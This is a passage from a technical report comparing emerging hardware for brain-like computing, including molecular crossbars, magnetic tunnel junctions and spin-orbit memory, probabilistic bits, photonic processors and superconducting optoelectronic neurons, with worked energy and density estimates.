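Other groups aim for low cost and flexibility more than density. *Brain-like synapse chip computes at 'lightning speed', dissolves in mins* (Uko, October 2026) describes a flexible 10 × 10 array of synapses printed from organic frameworks, which are porous materials made of linked molecules. RexMolón's *Chip neuromórfico imprimible* reports that what appears to be the same array responds in 26 nanoseconds and recognises handwritten digits with 97.23 per cent accuracy. A hundred synapses are too few for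 a normal digit-recognition network, so the accuracy probably comes from a simulation based on measurements of the devices.

### Density, speed and energy

The table compares the unrounded CrossNet estimate with the best results above. No single device has achieved all of these results.

| | CrossNet estimate | Achieved or projected since |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between wires | 6 nanometres | 30 nanometres |
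| Molecular devices in one system | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4,096 |
| Strengths per connection | 65, using 64 switches | 16,520, using one piece of film |
| Time per operation | 100 nanoseconds | 50 nanoseconds (projected) |
| Energy per multiplication and addition | 0.0002 pJ, without amplifiers | 0.5 pJ, with converters (projected) |
| Faulty devices | up to about half tolerable | 4 per cent |

Higher density was the main reason for using molecules, but it is the goal towards which molecular devices have made the least progress. Silicon flash memory with 280 stacked layers now stores almost exactly as many bits per square centimetre as the 2005 estimate had switches. Likharev and Strukov thought that silicon's progress would become very slow in the 2010s, partly because they doubted that extreme ultraviolet light could print chips through masks at a practical cost. Chipmakers now use this method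 for their most advanced processors.

All the switches in a CrossNet work in parallel, though, whereas flash can't multiply by all its stored bits at once. Molecular layers could also be stacked if they gave off little enough heat. Simonian and colleagues calculated about 4 watts per square centimetre for a layer of their switches with all of them on, and less than a quarter of that in a crossbar, where the devices need space between them. Ordinary cooling could still handle ten such layers, which would hold ten times as many switches as today's flash has bits. This is the strongest remaining case for single molecules, but the switch it depends on had only been simulated.

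The strongest reason to use molecular films is to save energy. Speed is a weaker reason, because silicon is already much faster than neurons. If 10^14 synapses each operated 0.7 times a second at the projected 0.5 pJ per operation, they would use about 35 watts, not far above the brain's 20. Reaching that figure would take 24 billion crossbars of the present size that drew no power between uses. Inputs would also have to be grouped so that each crossbar did useful work on all its rows at once. But only a few inputs are active at any moment in a brain-like network, so most of each crossbar's multiplications would be by zero.

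## Spintronics

Besides its electric charge, every electron has spin, a quantum property that makes it a tiny magnet. Spintronics stores and processes information in the direction of that spin. Unlike molecular electronics, it is already used in commercial memory chips, which keep their contents without power. Magnetic memory is fast and can be rewritten a huge number of times, but it takes up more space than competing types of memory.

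### The magnetic tunnel junction

In iron, cobalt and some of their alloys, electrons have less energy when their spins line up, so a whole piece of the metal acts as one magnet. A suitable thin layer has two stable directions, such as up and down, with an energy barrier between them. The direction stores one bit. Heat occasionally pushes the magnet over the barrier, on average after a time of roughly

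τ = 1 nanosecond × exp(E ÷ kT)

where E is the height of the barrier and kT is the thermal energy. A barrier above 60 kT generally keeps data safe for ten years, according to Joksas, AlMutairi and colleagues (2022), in *Memristive, Spintronic, and 2D-Materials-Based Devices to Improve and Complement Computing Hardware*. At exactly 60 kT a single bit would last 3.6 billion years on average. The margin is necessary because chips hold so many bits. A 64-gigabit chip with this barrier would still lose nearly 200 bits in a decade.

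To read the bit electrically, engineers use a magnetic tunnel junction, which has two magnetic layers separated by an insulating film, usually magnesium oxide, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. One layer has a fixed magnetic direction, and the direction of the other, the free layer, can flip. An electron keeps its spin as it tunnels, so it can cross only if the far side has a vacant state with the same spin. More such states are available when the two layers point the same way, so the resistance is lower. Engineers state the difference as a percentage of the lower resistance, so a junction with a resistance change of 182 per cent has 2.82 times as much resistance when the layers point in opposite directions.

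### Switching with a current

Early magnetic memories flipped the free layer's magnetization with the magnetic field of a nearby wire. That field depends on the total current in the wire, so smaller cells did not need less current. Spin-transfer torque avoids this problem by sending the current through the junction. Most of the electrons that leave the fixed layer have spins aligned with its magnetization. When they enter the free layer, they transfer some of their angular momentum to it and turn its magnetization. A current in the opposite direction turns it back. A smaller junction needs less current, but the whole write current passes through the insulating film and gradually damages it.

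Spin-orbit torque keeps the write current out of the film. The current runs through a strip of heavy metal, such as tungsten, under the free layer. Electrons with opposite spins drift to opposite sides of the strip, so electrons with one spin direction collect at the top and turn the free layer's magnetization. *Evaluation of Wafer-Scale SOT-MRAM for Analog Crossbar Array Applications* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that spin-orbit torque can use as little as a tenth of the energy of spin-transfer torque. However, its cell is larger, because it has three terminals and usually needs two transistors.

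A spin-orbit current alone can't control which way the free layer's magnetization ends up if its stable directions are up and down. The current tips it sideways, and it may then fall either way. Without an extra magnetic field, writing succeeds only half the time, according to *Why SOT-MRAM can replace SRAM in future cache memories*, by the Belgian research centre imec. Applying a field from outside is impractical in a product, so imec built a small magnet into the strip.

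A newer method also uses the angular momentum of electrons' orbits around atoms. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *High-performance orbital-torque magnetic memory on the 300-mm platform*, put 6 nanometres of titanium under 1.5 nanometres of tungsten. A current in the titanium produces a flow of orbital angular momentum, and the tungsten converts it into spin. Their junctions switched with 0.18 volts and 232 microamps, where earlier spin-orbit devices typically needed at least 400 microamps:

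0.18 V × 232 × 10^-6 A × 2 × 10^-9 s ≈ 0.08 pJ

| Device | Switching time | Write energy per bit | Rewrites | Resistance change | Size of junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 10 nanoseconds | 0.35 pJ (at 10 nanoseconds) | over 10^12 | 150% | 75 × 230 nanometres |
| imec (best of several devices) | 0.3 nanoseconds | under 0.1 pJ | over 10^15 | not given | not given |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2 nanoseconds | 0.08 pJ | 10^12 | up to 182% | 60 × 130 nanometres |

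Zeng and colleagues checked 2,000 devices and found that more than 99.95 per cent worked, but they switched the junctions in an external magnetic field of 35 millitesla, and a product would have to work without one. The strips also need to convert current into spin more efficiently. *Orbital and Spin-Orbit Torque Interplay in Ta/W-based Magnetic Tunnel Junctions* (Biagi, Capriata and colleagues, 2026) puts the efficiency of present spin-orbit devices at up to about 45 per cent, while the small transistors of advanced chips can supply enough current only if efficiency reaches about 80 per cent.

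These energies are for the junction alone. A complete memory also uses energy to charge its wires and run its control circuits. Clarke (2022), in *IEDM*, reports that a 14-nanometre memory from Samsung used 25 pJ to write each bit. That is about 300 times the figure for Zeng and colleagues' device.

Even 0.08 pJ is about 28 million times the Landauer limit. Nearly all of that energy heats the metal strip, since the barrier is only about 2.4 × 10^-7 pJ high. *Altermagnetic spintronics* (2025) reports that experimental magnetic bits have worked at the Landauer limit, but only when they took more than a microsecond to switch. That is too slow for a conventional processor but easily fast enough for a brain-like machine, because neurons fire at most once a millisecond. Such a machine would also need wires and control circuits that waste as little energy as the magnets.

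### One bit per junction

A digital memory only needs two distinguishable states. In Zeng and colleagues' junctions, the resistance gap between the states was about 31 times the standard deviation of the lower resistance, and still 23 times at 125 °C. Fast, reliable reading needs about 20 times. The two states are also stable because the magnet settles in one direction or the other, whereas a phase-change device can stop at any resistance in between and then drift.

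The same stability makes a junction a poor store for graded weights, and the small resistance change would limit it even if the free layer could stop halfway. Carletti, Song and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy, High-Performance In-Memory Computing*, measured a change of about 170 per cent and a variation between devices of about 5 per cent. To keep neighbouring levels three standard deviations clear of the midpoint between them, each level needs about

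1.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.35

times the resistance of the one below. The whole range is a factor of 2.7, and 1.35³ is about 2.5, so only four levels would fit. A device whose resistance changed tenfold would have room for eight.

A junction in its high-resistance "off" state also leaks, passing 37 per cent as much current as one in its low-resistance "on" state, so a column of 256 "off" junctions passes as much as 95 "on" ones. Carletti and colleagues cancel this background by using pairs of junctions and subtracting the second's current from the first's, as other crossbars do for negative weights. The weight is 1 if only the first is on, −1 if only the second is on, and 0 if both are off.

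Carletti and colleagues simulated networks with these three weight values, the largest of which had 41.6 million weights, and found that a 5 per cent variation did not reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues simulated similar weights using measurements of their own devices, which varied by about 10 per cent. Their network recognised 88 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 98.2 per cent with perfect devices, though adding noise during training recovered up to 6 percentage points. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the neurons in Carletti and colleagues' networks, which output only one bit, so an error in the sum matters only if it changes the sign.

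Both teams tested image recognition, and neither built the whole network. Some language models have three-valued weights, including the one that Abreu and colleagues adapted for Loihi 2. A pair of junctions could represent each weight in those models exactly.

### Magnetic memory on the market

Chipmakers mostly use magnetic memory inside controllers for cars and small devices, where it replaces flash. It writes in about 200 nanoseconds, while embedded flash takes tens of microseconds. In 2026 Samsung announced that it had developed an 8-nanometre version with yields high enough for mass production (Mertens, 2026, *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process*). *Advancing Automotive Memory* (Nenni, 2026) describes a 128-megabit memory of this generation that reads in 8 nanoseconds, works from −40 to 150 °C and has cells of 0.017 square micrometres.

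Samsung's new version writes 62.5 per cent faster than the 14-nanometre one but is only 11.5 per cent denser. Joksas and colleagues explain that magnetic cells shrink slowly because the transistor under each one must be large enough to supply the write current. Spin-orbit memory is much further from the market. MRAM-Info's *Researchers from TSMC, ITRI, Stanford and YMCT developed a 64-kilobit SOT-MRAM* describes an array that switches in a nanosecond but holds only about a two-thousandth as much as the car memory.

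Two memory companies, Kioxia and SK hynix, have made much smaller cells by removing the transistor. They put a selector in series with each junction at the crossing of two wires. The selector is a two-terminal switch that conducts only above a certain voltage, so it takes up no extra area. Kioxia (2024) announced cells whose wires repeat every 41 nanometres, and Kioxia's *World’s Highest Density 64Gbit MRAM with Novel Reading Technique* (2025) describes a 64-gigabit chip with cells of that size:

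41 nm × 41 nm = 0.001681 square micrometres

That is a tenth the area of Samsung's cell. Such a cell is hard to read because the current that turns the selector on can also flip the junction. The chip therefore charges a wire and lets it discharge through the cell until the selector turns off. The voltage left on the wire depends on the junction's state, and very little current has to flow.

### Samsung's magnetic crossbar

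In 2022, researchers at Samsung and Harvard published the best-known demonstration of in-memory computing with magnetic junctions, a 64 × 64 crossbar. Most crossbars add up the currents in each column, but magnetic junctions usually have low resistance, so the total current would be large. Shao, Wang and Yang explain in *Efficient AI with MRAM* that the Samsung team added resistances instead. The cells in each column are connected in series, so the same small current flows through all of them. A circuit measures how long the column takes to reach a set voltage, which gives the total resistance.

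Each cell multiplies a one-bit input by a one-bit weight. Semiconductor Engineering's *A crossbar array of magnetoresistive memory devices for in-memory computing* gives the results:

| Task | What ran on the crossbar | Accuracy | Same network in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | A two-layer network | 93.23% | 95.24% |
| Handwritten digits | Nothing: an eight-layer network, emulated with measured errors | 98.86% | 99.28% |
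| Finding faces | One layer of a ten-layer network | 93.4% | not given |

The crossbar did 262 trillion operations per joule, far more than the 9.76 trillion of the HERMES phase-change chip, but the crossbar's operations were only one-bit. If the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, 262 trillion one-bit operations take as much energy as about 16 trillion four-bit ones. An Nvidia Rubin GPU does 14 trillion four-bit operations per joule at its peak. The crossbar's circuits used a much older, 28-nanometre process, so a modern version should do more operations per joule. Like other in-memory chips, the crossbar also does not need a large batch.

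Spin-orbit junctions allow a different solution to the problem of high current. Their write current doesn't cross the insulating film, so designers can make the film thicker to raise the resistance. Carletti and colleagues describe junctions with resistances above a million ohms and calculate that wire losses are negligible in grids of up to 256 × 256.

Fast writing would also help with attention, which needs new keys and values for every token. At a thousand rewrites a second, a junction would take more than 30 years to reach 10^12 rewrites, while memristors that survive 5,000 would last five seconds. Carletti and colleagues found that their simulated networks worked normally even if 2 per cent of writes failed, so the chip could write each bit with a single short pulse and skip the checking that most analog memories need.

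### Oscillators that recognise speech

A steady current can keep the free layer's magnetisation circling instead of flipping it. The junction's resistance then oscillates, typically hundreds of millions of times a second or faster. The strength of the oscillation depends non-linearly on the current, as a neuron's output does on its input. It takes a short time to settle after the current changes, so the oscillator has a brief memory of recent inputs.

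In 2017, Jacob Torrejon and colleagues used a single oscillator to recognise spoken digits. They filtered each recording into frequency bands, mixed the bands in a fixed random pattern and fed the result to the oscillator as a changing current. They measured the oscillation at 400 successive moments for each slice of sound, so that one device could act as 400 neurons. An ordinary computer then learned how to weight the measurements. The system identified up to 99.6 per cent of the digits, partly because the filter imitated the inner ear. Accuracy was much lower with a simpler filter.

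In 2018 Miguel Romera and colleagues connected four oscillators and trained them to recognise vowels. They converted each vowel into two microwave signals. An oscillator synchronises with a signal if their frequencies are close enough, and the combination of synchronised oscillators identified the vowel. To train the network, the team adjusted the current through each oscillator, which shifts its frequency. The trained network recognised about 89 per cent of the vowels.

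These experiments show that a junction can work as a neuron, but making neurons smaller saves limited space. A neuron made from transistors is typically several micrometres wide, according to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2020). One that is three micrometres wide covers about 9 square micrometres. Its synapses would cover another 8 square micrometres if it had 1,000 of them at five bits each, even with the smallest magnetic cells. Shrinking the neuron to nothing would therefore save about half the total area, and a smaller share if it had as many synapses as a typical brain cell.

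### Probabilistic bits

A junction with a low energy barrier is useless as a memory because heat keeps flipping it. It is a good source of random bits, though. With a barrier of 3 kT, the formula for a magnet's lifetime gives an average of 20 nanoseconds between flips. *CMOS-integrated superparamagnetic tunnel junction-based p-bit* (2026) describes a circuit that combines such a junction with ordinary transistors to make a probabilistic bit, or p-bit. An input I controls how often the output is 1:

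probability of 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−I)

The output is 1 with probability 0.5 when I = 0 and with probability greater than 0.99 when I = 5.

*Metrics for spin-based computing* (2025) describes how William Borders and colleagues used eight p-bits, connected by a microcontroller, to find the factors of whole numbers. The largest was 945. A smaller example shows the method. To factor 35, let the p-bits represent two odd numbers, X and Y, between 1 and 7. An odd number always ends in a binary 1, so each needs only two p-bits. The error to minimise is

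(X × Y − 35)²

Suppose the p-bits represent X = 3 and Y = 7, where the error is 196. Flipping any one of the four bits gives an error of 784, 196, 400 or 676. None is lower, so a program that accepted only improvements would stop there. P-bits keep flipping at random, although they are more likely to move to states with smaller errors. They may change X to 7, which leaves the error at 196. One more flip can then change X to 5, which reduces the error to zero.

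Borders and colleagues factored 945 to test the hardware; the number is small enough to factor by hand. The microcontroller calculated each p-bit's input, and the junctions supplied only the random choices. Other groups have since used p-bits for optimisation, machine learning and simulating quantum systems. *250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine* (2025) describes a larger machine with 250 junctions.

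Nihal Sanjay Singh and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a junction-based p-bit can replace up to 10,000 transistors in the ordinary circuits that make random choices, and use about a hundredth of the energy. The benefit depends on how often a program makes random choices. A language model with a trillion weights does about two trillion operations per token but makes only one random choice, so it would save almost no energy even if that choice took none. Boltzmann machines, an older kind of neural network, make a random choice for every neuron at every step and would benefit far more, but no leading AI system is one. Some of the brain's synapses pass on only a fraction of the spikes they receive, so a machine that copied the brain closely might also need a lot of randomness.

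Randomness can also help simple synapses learn. A weight that can only be 1 or −1 can't change by a small amount, but it can flip with a small probability. Liu and colleagues simulated a network that learned in this way to sort pictures of clothing. It reached 83 per cent accuracy, close to the best possible for that network, when every junction behaved like the same measured device. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent when the simulation included the measured differences between junctions, because the chance of flipping at a given voltage varied from device to device.

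### Spin logic and skyrmions

Magnets could also replace transistors as switches. Sasikanth Manipatruni and colleagues at Intel proposed magnetoelectric spin-orbit logic in 2019. The input voltage reverses the electric polarisation of a material, which flips a magnet attached to it. A current through the magnet passes into a second material, which deflects it to one side or the other depending on the magnet's direction. The deflected current is the input to the next switch. Manipatruni's team projected that switching would use 10 to 30 times less energy than in CMOS, at a fifth of the voltage.

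The lower voltage may be the more valuable part. The energy used by the wires depends on the square of the voltage (½CV²), so a fifth of the voltage would cut it 25-fold. But experimental devices have produced outputs far too weak to drive the next switch, and nobody has built a processor from them.

Skyrmions are small whirls in the magnetisation of a film, often tens of nanometres across. They hold together like particles, and a current can push them along. A device could store a graded weight as the number of skyrmions under a junction, with each one changing the resistance slightly. In 2020 Kyung Mee Song and colleagues built a synapse of this kind, and a network simulated from its measured behaviour recognised about 89 per cent of handwritten digits. Skyrmions tend to drift sideways as they move, which makes them hard to steer. The small resistance change is also still a problem, because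 dividing a 2.7-fold change into 32 levels leaves steps of about 3 per cent, less than the 5 per cent difference between otherwise identical junctions.

### A brain's worth of magnetic weights

Five ordinary junctions can store any of 32 levels, slightly more than the 26 strengths that Bartol and colleagues distinguished in real synapses. At that rate, 10^14 weights need 5 × 10^14 junctions. With the smallest cells built so far, they would cover

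5 × 10^14 × 0.001681 square micrometres ≈ 0.84 square metres,

or about 7,300 of the 64-gigabit chips. Samsung's 8-nanometre cells would need 8.5 square metres. Flash could store the same weights in about 175 square centimetres, a fiftieth of the area of the smallest magnetic cells. The magnetic version could still be compact. If manufacturers ground the silicon down to a tenth of a millimetre and stacked it, 0.84 square metres would have a volume of 84 cubic centimetres, about 6 per cent of the brain's, before wiring and cooling.

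Writing every weight once would take

5 × 10^14 × 0.08 pJ = 40 joules,

which the brain uses in two seconds. At the 25 pJ per bit of Samsung's complete memory, it would take 12,500 joules, or ten minutes of the brain's power. Suppose the machine spent 10 watts on learning, half of what a brain uses for everything. It could then rewrite all its weights every four seconds at the lower figure and every 21 minutes at the higher one. Either rate is probably enough, since learning something new should change only a small share of the weights. But the 0.08 pJ junction is a spin-orbit device with a much larger cell than Kioxia's, and no existing cell combines its low write energy with the highest density.

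Using the weights also takes power. The brain uses each synapse about 0.7 times a second, which corresponds to 3.5 × 10^14 one-bit multiplications per second for five-bit weights. At the efficiency of Samsung's crossbar, that would take 2.7 watts if all 64 rows had useful work to do at each step, or about 170 watts if only one row carried a signal.

Spin is little help in moving signals over such a large area. In copper, electrons lose their spin direction within about a micrometre, so signals between distant parts of the machine would have to travel as charge on ordinary wires. At 0.4 pJ per centimetre, sending one bit across a square of 0.84 square metres takes about 37 pJ, more than 400 times the energy needed to write it to the best junction.

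Magnetic memory would therefore make most sense for the weights that change often. Nobody knows what share of the weights would have to change as the machine learned during use, but if it were 1 per cent, their junctions would cover only 84 square centimetres. A denser memory that tolerates fewer rewrites could hold the rest.

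## Light and superconducting circuits

Light can carry a bit over long distances using much less energy than a wire. The saving could be large, since the human cortex uses far more energy for communication than for computation. Superconducting circuits, which conduct without resistance when very cold, are better suited to fast computation. Jeffrey Shainline and colleagues, formerly at the American standards institute NIST, have designed neurons that compute with superconductors and signal with light.

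### Signals without charged wires

A pulse of light can carry a bit through a waveguide, a narrow transparent channel on the chip, without having to charge a wire. The sender only has to supply enough photons (particles of light) for the receiver to detect the pulse.

Primavera and Shainline (2021), in *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware*, calculate how many photons that takes. In the simplest receiver that works at room temperature, light frees electrons in a photodiode, and their charge switches a transistor. Suppose the parts have a capacitance of 1 femtofarad (10^-15 farads), the transistor needs 0.8 volts, and the photodiode produces 1.2 amps per watt of light. The light must then deliver

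10^-15 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.7 × 10^-15 joules, or 0.0007 pJ,

which is about 5,000 photons. Real light sources waste most of their energy, and waveguides absorb some of the light. If 1 per cent of the energy arrives, a bit takes 0.07 pJ, as much as charging 2 millimetres of wire. Over longer distances light is cheaper. A wire across 0.84 square metres of magnetic memory would need 37 pJ per bit, about 500 times as much, though a waveguide of that length would also lose more light.

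Light can also reach many receivers at once. A transistor can't charge a thousand long wires quickly, so electronic brain-like chips send spikes over a shared network, where messages may have to wait for one another. A waveguide can have a thousand branches that each take a small share of the light. The source must emit a thousand times as many photons as it would for one receiver, but the signals don't have to wait.

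Faster signals also allow a larger machine. In *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, Shainline (2018) calculates that a network covering 100,000 square metres, the area of a large data centre, could combine information from all its parts a million times a second. If it did so only four times a second, the rate of one of the brain's slow rhythms, the network could cover the Earth's surface.

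### Multiplying with light

The simplest optical multiplier is a filter. If light of brightness x passes through a filter that transmits a fraction w, the light that comes out has brightness wx. Designers can make such a filter from a microring, a tiny circular waveguide that draws off light of one wavelength from a straight waveguide beside it. Tuning the ring changes how much light it removes. Suppose two inputs use different wavelengths, with brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.5, and their rings let through 0.5 and 0.4 of the light. A detector that receives both measures

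0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6,

the same kind of weighted sum that a crossbar produces. Negative weights take a second detector, just as they take a second device in a crossbar.

Another method uses interferometers, each of which splits a beam between two paths, delays the light in one of them, and recombines them. The waves reinforce each other at one exit and partly cancel at the other. With a delay of φ, measured as an angle, a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light leaves by the first exit, so a delay of 60° sends 75 per cent to the first exit and 25 per cent to the second. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a whole vector by a matrix in the time light takes to cross it.

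The results are inexact because photons arrive at random. As with the charged particles in Cannell's estimate for synapses, distinguishing 2^b levels takes roughly 4^b of them. At an infrared wavelength of 1.5 micrometres, each photon carries 1.3 × 10^-19 joules:

| Precision of the result | Photons | Light energy at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 | 0.00003 pJ |
| 8 bits | about 65,000 | 0.009 pJ |
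| 16 bits | about 4.3 billion | 570 pJ |

One measurement can cover the sum of hundreds of products, so 8 bits are cheap and 16 bits are not.

Optical processors need electronics for most other jobs. Photons pass through one another without interacting, so light cannot easily apply the non-linear function at the end of each neuron. Light is also hard to store. A chip therefore has to convert each result into an electrical signal, then into a digital number, and later back into light. The optical parts are too large for a chip to hold a whole model's weights, so the processor must keep fetching weights from ordinary memory and resetting its filters. Wright and colleagues' proposed block of glass would avoid the fetching, but only by fixing the weights permanently.

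In *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), the American company Lightmatter described a photonic processor that runs standard AI models without modification. Lightmatter reported that the processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It uses a 16-bit format in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor, which reduces the precision the light has to provide.

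The processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light:

65.5 trillion ÷ 79.6 watts ≈ 0.82 trillion operations per joule

An H100 at its peak does 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule and is 15 times as fast as Lightmatter's photonic processor. Light accounts for only 2 per cent of the photonic processor's power, so better lasers would save little. Its six chips contain a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. Lightmatter also concedes that there is no practical replacement for today's memory, which any photonic processor would still need. Jiang (2026) reports in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab* that a photonic computing laboratory opened in Shanghai in June 2026, and that its director said fundamental scientific challenges kept such chips from reaching their theoretical performance.

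### Optical links in data centres

Light is already useful for connecting electronic chips. Google joins groups of its TPUs through optical switches, in which small mirrors steer light from one fibre to another. An ordinary switch converts each message to electricity, reads its address and converts the message back to light. The mirrors avoid both conversions, but they can't read addresses, so the operator has to set up the paths beforehand. This suits AI models because the chips running them exchange results in a regular pattern.

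Google's mirror switches have 136 ports, according to *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026). PsiQuantum, which develops quantum computers based on light, has put a switch on a chip. Its laboratory prototype loses less light than rival designs but has only eight ports. The start-up Salience Labs is also developing an optical switch for AI systems (Morgan, 2026, *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch*). Researchers at Peking University connected standard electronic chips using an all-optical network and algorithms designed for it. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reports a hundredfold gain in speed, but the chips still compute electronically.

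Lightmatter, too, now concentrates on optical connections between chips, which it considers the more urgent problem, and treats its photonic processor as research for the future.

### The Josephson junction

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a barrier thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. Below a certain critical current, electrons cross without any voltage. When the current exceeds that limit, the junction produces a voltage pulse lasting a few trillionths of a second and lets through one fluxon, the smallest unit of magnetic flux that a superconducting loop can hold. The energy is roughly the critical current times this unit of flux. For a critical current of 50 microamps:

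50 × 10^-6 × 2.07 × 10^-15 ≈ 10^-19 joules

This is about a thousandth of the energy a transistor on a current chip needs to switch. A junction can also switch 10^11 times a second, more than 50 times per clock cycle of an H100.

The usual superconductor, niobium, works only below 9.3 kelvin, so the circuits sit in liquid helium at about 4 kelvin. (Superconducting quantum computers need to be about a hundred times colder.) Removing heat at that temperature takes a lot of power. For each watt of heat, even a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin uses at least

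(300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 watts.

Primavera and Shainline report that the best real cooling systems need a little under 400 watts, but they assume 1,000 watts to be cautious. Cooling cancels the junction's entire energy advantage over the transistor at 1,000 watts, but leaves it two and a half times more energy-efficient at 400. In either case, the junction is still faster, and superconducting circuits use no power while they hold a current.

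### Neurons that signal with single photons

*Optoelectronic Intelligence* (Shainline, 2020) argues for combining light with superconducting circuits, starting from the weaknesses of each. A Josephson junction can usually drive only two others directly, so reaching a thousand synapses would take a large tree of extra junctions. Lasers that fire like neurons use too much power for a brain-sized network, and optical schemes that give each neuron its own wavelength can fit only about ten neurons, or perhaps a hundred, in each waveguide.

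Shared networks limit how often neurons built from silicon electronics can fire. Shainline cites an estimate that 250 million electronic neurons would fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, the disc from which manufacturers cut chips. With 1,000 connections each, they could fire only about ten times a second before the network became congested. But by Lennie's figures, real neurons fire less than once a second on average, so electronic neurons could match the brain's speed except perhaps during bursts, when many neurons fire together. Light is therefore necessary only if the machine has to run much faster than a brain.

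Each synapse in Shainline's design begins with a superconducting wire, far thinner than a hair, that carries a current of about 10 microamps. A single photon has enough energy to make the wire resistive for a moment. The current then diverts through a Josephson junction and pushes the junction over its critical current. The junction emits fluxons until the wire recovers. A second, steady current through the junction determines how many fluxons it emits, and so sets the synapse's weight. In one simulation, a strong synapse produced 1,346 fluxons from a single photon.

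The fluxons add current to a superconducting loop, and a small resistor lets this current drain away:

rate of change of I = (current per fluxon × fluxons per second) − I ÷ τ

Here I is the current in the loop and τ is the time it takes to fall to about a third. The loop behaves like the leaky neurons on neuromorphic chips, except that it adds its inputs as a physical current. Magnetic coupling passes the currents from many synapses to the neuron. When the total reaches a threshold, an amplifier switches on a tiny light source, and waveguides carry its light to the neuron's targets.

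A separate superconducting loop stores each weight as a current that circulates indefinitely. A loop 5 micrometres square can hold more than a thousand distinguishable levels, and rewriting it doesn't wear it out, so the design suits a machine that keeps learning. But if the refrigerator fails and the loops warm up, the weights are lost, so a machine that had spent years learning would need a copy of its weights in another kind of memory.

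Neurons could also use light without superconductors. Primavera and Shainline compare designs with and without them and think both could work. A superconducting detector catches 99 per cent of pulses if seven photons arrive on average, where a photodiode needs 5,000. Cooling the detector uses nearly all the energy this saves, so the two designs use about the same energy per link overall. But the light sources in the superconducting design can be a thousand times dimmer. This helps because manufacturers have never found a good way to build light sources into silicon chips by the million. Silicon itself also emits light better when cold.

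Photodiodes also leak current when idle. If each leaked 1 nanoamp at 1 volt, 10^14 of them would use 100 kilowatts even with no neurons firing. Superconducting detectors have no such leakage, which matters most for neurons that seldom fire.

### A brain's worth of wafers

The waveguides are a micrometre or so wide, and they take up most of the space. For a wafer of radius r with p layers of waveguides spaced w apart, and k connections per neuron, Shainline estimates the number of neurons as

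N = 2√2 × r² × (p ÷ wk)²

With six layers, a spacing of 1.5 micrometres and 1,000 connections per neuron, a wafer would hold about a million neurons and a billion synapses. A network with 10^14 synapses would need 100,000 wafers. With the electronic neurons he cites, it would need about 400.

The number of wafers also depends on how many connections each neuron has. Doubling the connections per neuron cuts the number of neurons on a wafer to a quarter, and so halves the number of synapses. If each neuron had 10,000 connections, as many cortical neurons do, the same 10^14 synapses would need a million wafers, unless manufacturers added more layers of waveguides.

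Shainline's own example is smaller, with 10 billion neurons on 10,000 wafers. He expects it to fit in a cube two metres on a side, with helium flowing between the stacked wafers and optical fibres connecting the stacks. Each wafer would give off about a watt, so the machine would use about 10 kilowatts at 4 kelvin and 10 megawatts with cooling. He thinks a single chip factory could build several of these machines a year, because the circuits don't need the finest manufacturing processes.

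At the same power per wafer, 100,000 wafers would use 100 megawatts, about 6 per cent of what Colossus 2 draws. They would run about 30,000 times as fast as a brain. Dividing the power by that speed gives 3.3 kilowatts for each brain's worth of activity, over 150 times what a brain uses. Most of the energy goes into making light, and Shainline assumes that only one part in 10,000 of that energy becomes useful light.

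### Cooling and the energy advantage

Shainline, Primavera and Jeff Chiles compare their superconducting design with GPUs in a chapter of *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that their design uses 0.01 pJ for an 8-bit multiplication and addition, and 0.09 pJ to send an 8-bit number across the network. Both figures include 500 watts of cooling power per watt of heat removed. For a GPU, they use 0.2 pJ for the arithmetic and 40 pJ to fetch the number from memory. By these figures, the superconducting design is about 400 times as energy-efficient.

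Nearly all of that advantage comes from memory access. On arithmetic alone, the ratio is 20. The comparison assumes that the GPU fetches a number for every multiplication, which is roughly true with one user but not with a large batch. The table compares the 0.1 pJ total, adjusted for different refrigerators, with an H100, which uses about 28 pJ per weight for one user and 0.7 pJ when fully busy.

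| Watts of cooling per watt | Superconducting design | Advantage with one user | Advantage over a busy H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (theoretical minimum) | 0.015 pJ | 1,900 times | 47 times |
| 400 (best systems) | 0.08 pJ | 350 times | 9 times |
| 500 (assumed in the chapter) | 0.1 pJ | 280 times | 7 times |
| 1,000 (small laboratory systems) | 0.2 pJ | 140 times | 3.5 times |

Even with an ordinary laboratory refrigerator, then, the design would beat a GPU. But these are projections for hardware that nobody has built, and they depend on an efficient light source. Seven photons carry 0.9 × 10^-18 joules. If a fraction η of the energy supplied reaches the detector as light, the energy per synaptic operation, with 500-fold cooling, is

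0.9 × 10^-18 × 500 ÷ η joules.

An efficiency of 1 per cent gives 0.045 pJ, within the range of 0.03 to 0.3 pJ that Olin-Ammentorp estimates for the brain. An efficiency of 0.1 per cent, which Shainline considers desirable for large systems, gives 0.45 pJ. The first complete link that his group made on a chip had an efficiency of 5 × 10^-7, which gives 900 pJ. The light source would have to improve about 2,000-fold for the link to reach 0.1 per cent.

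### From single synapses to a thousand weights

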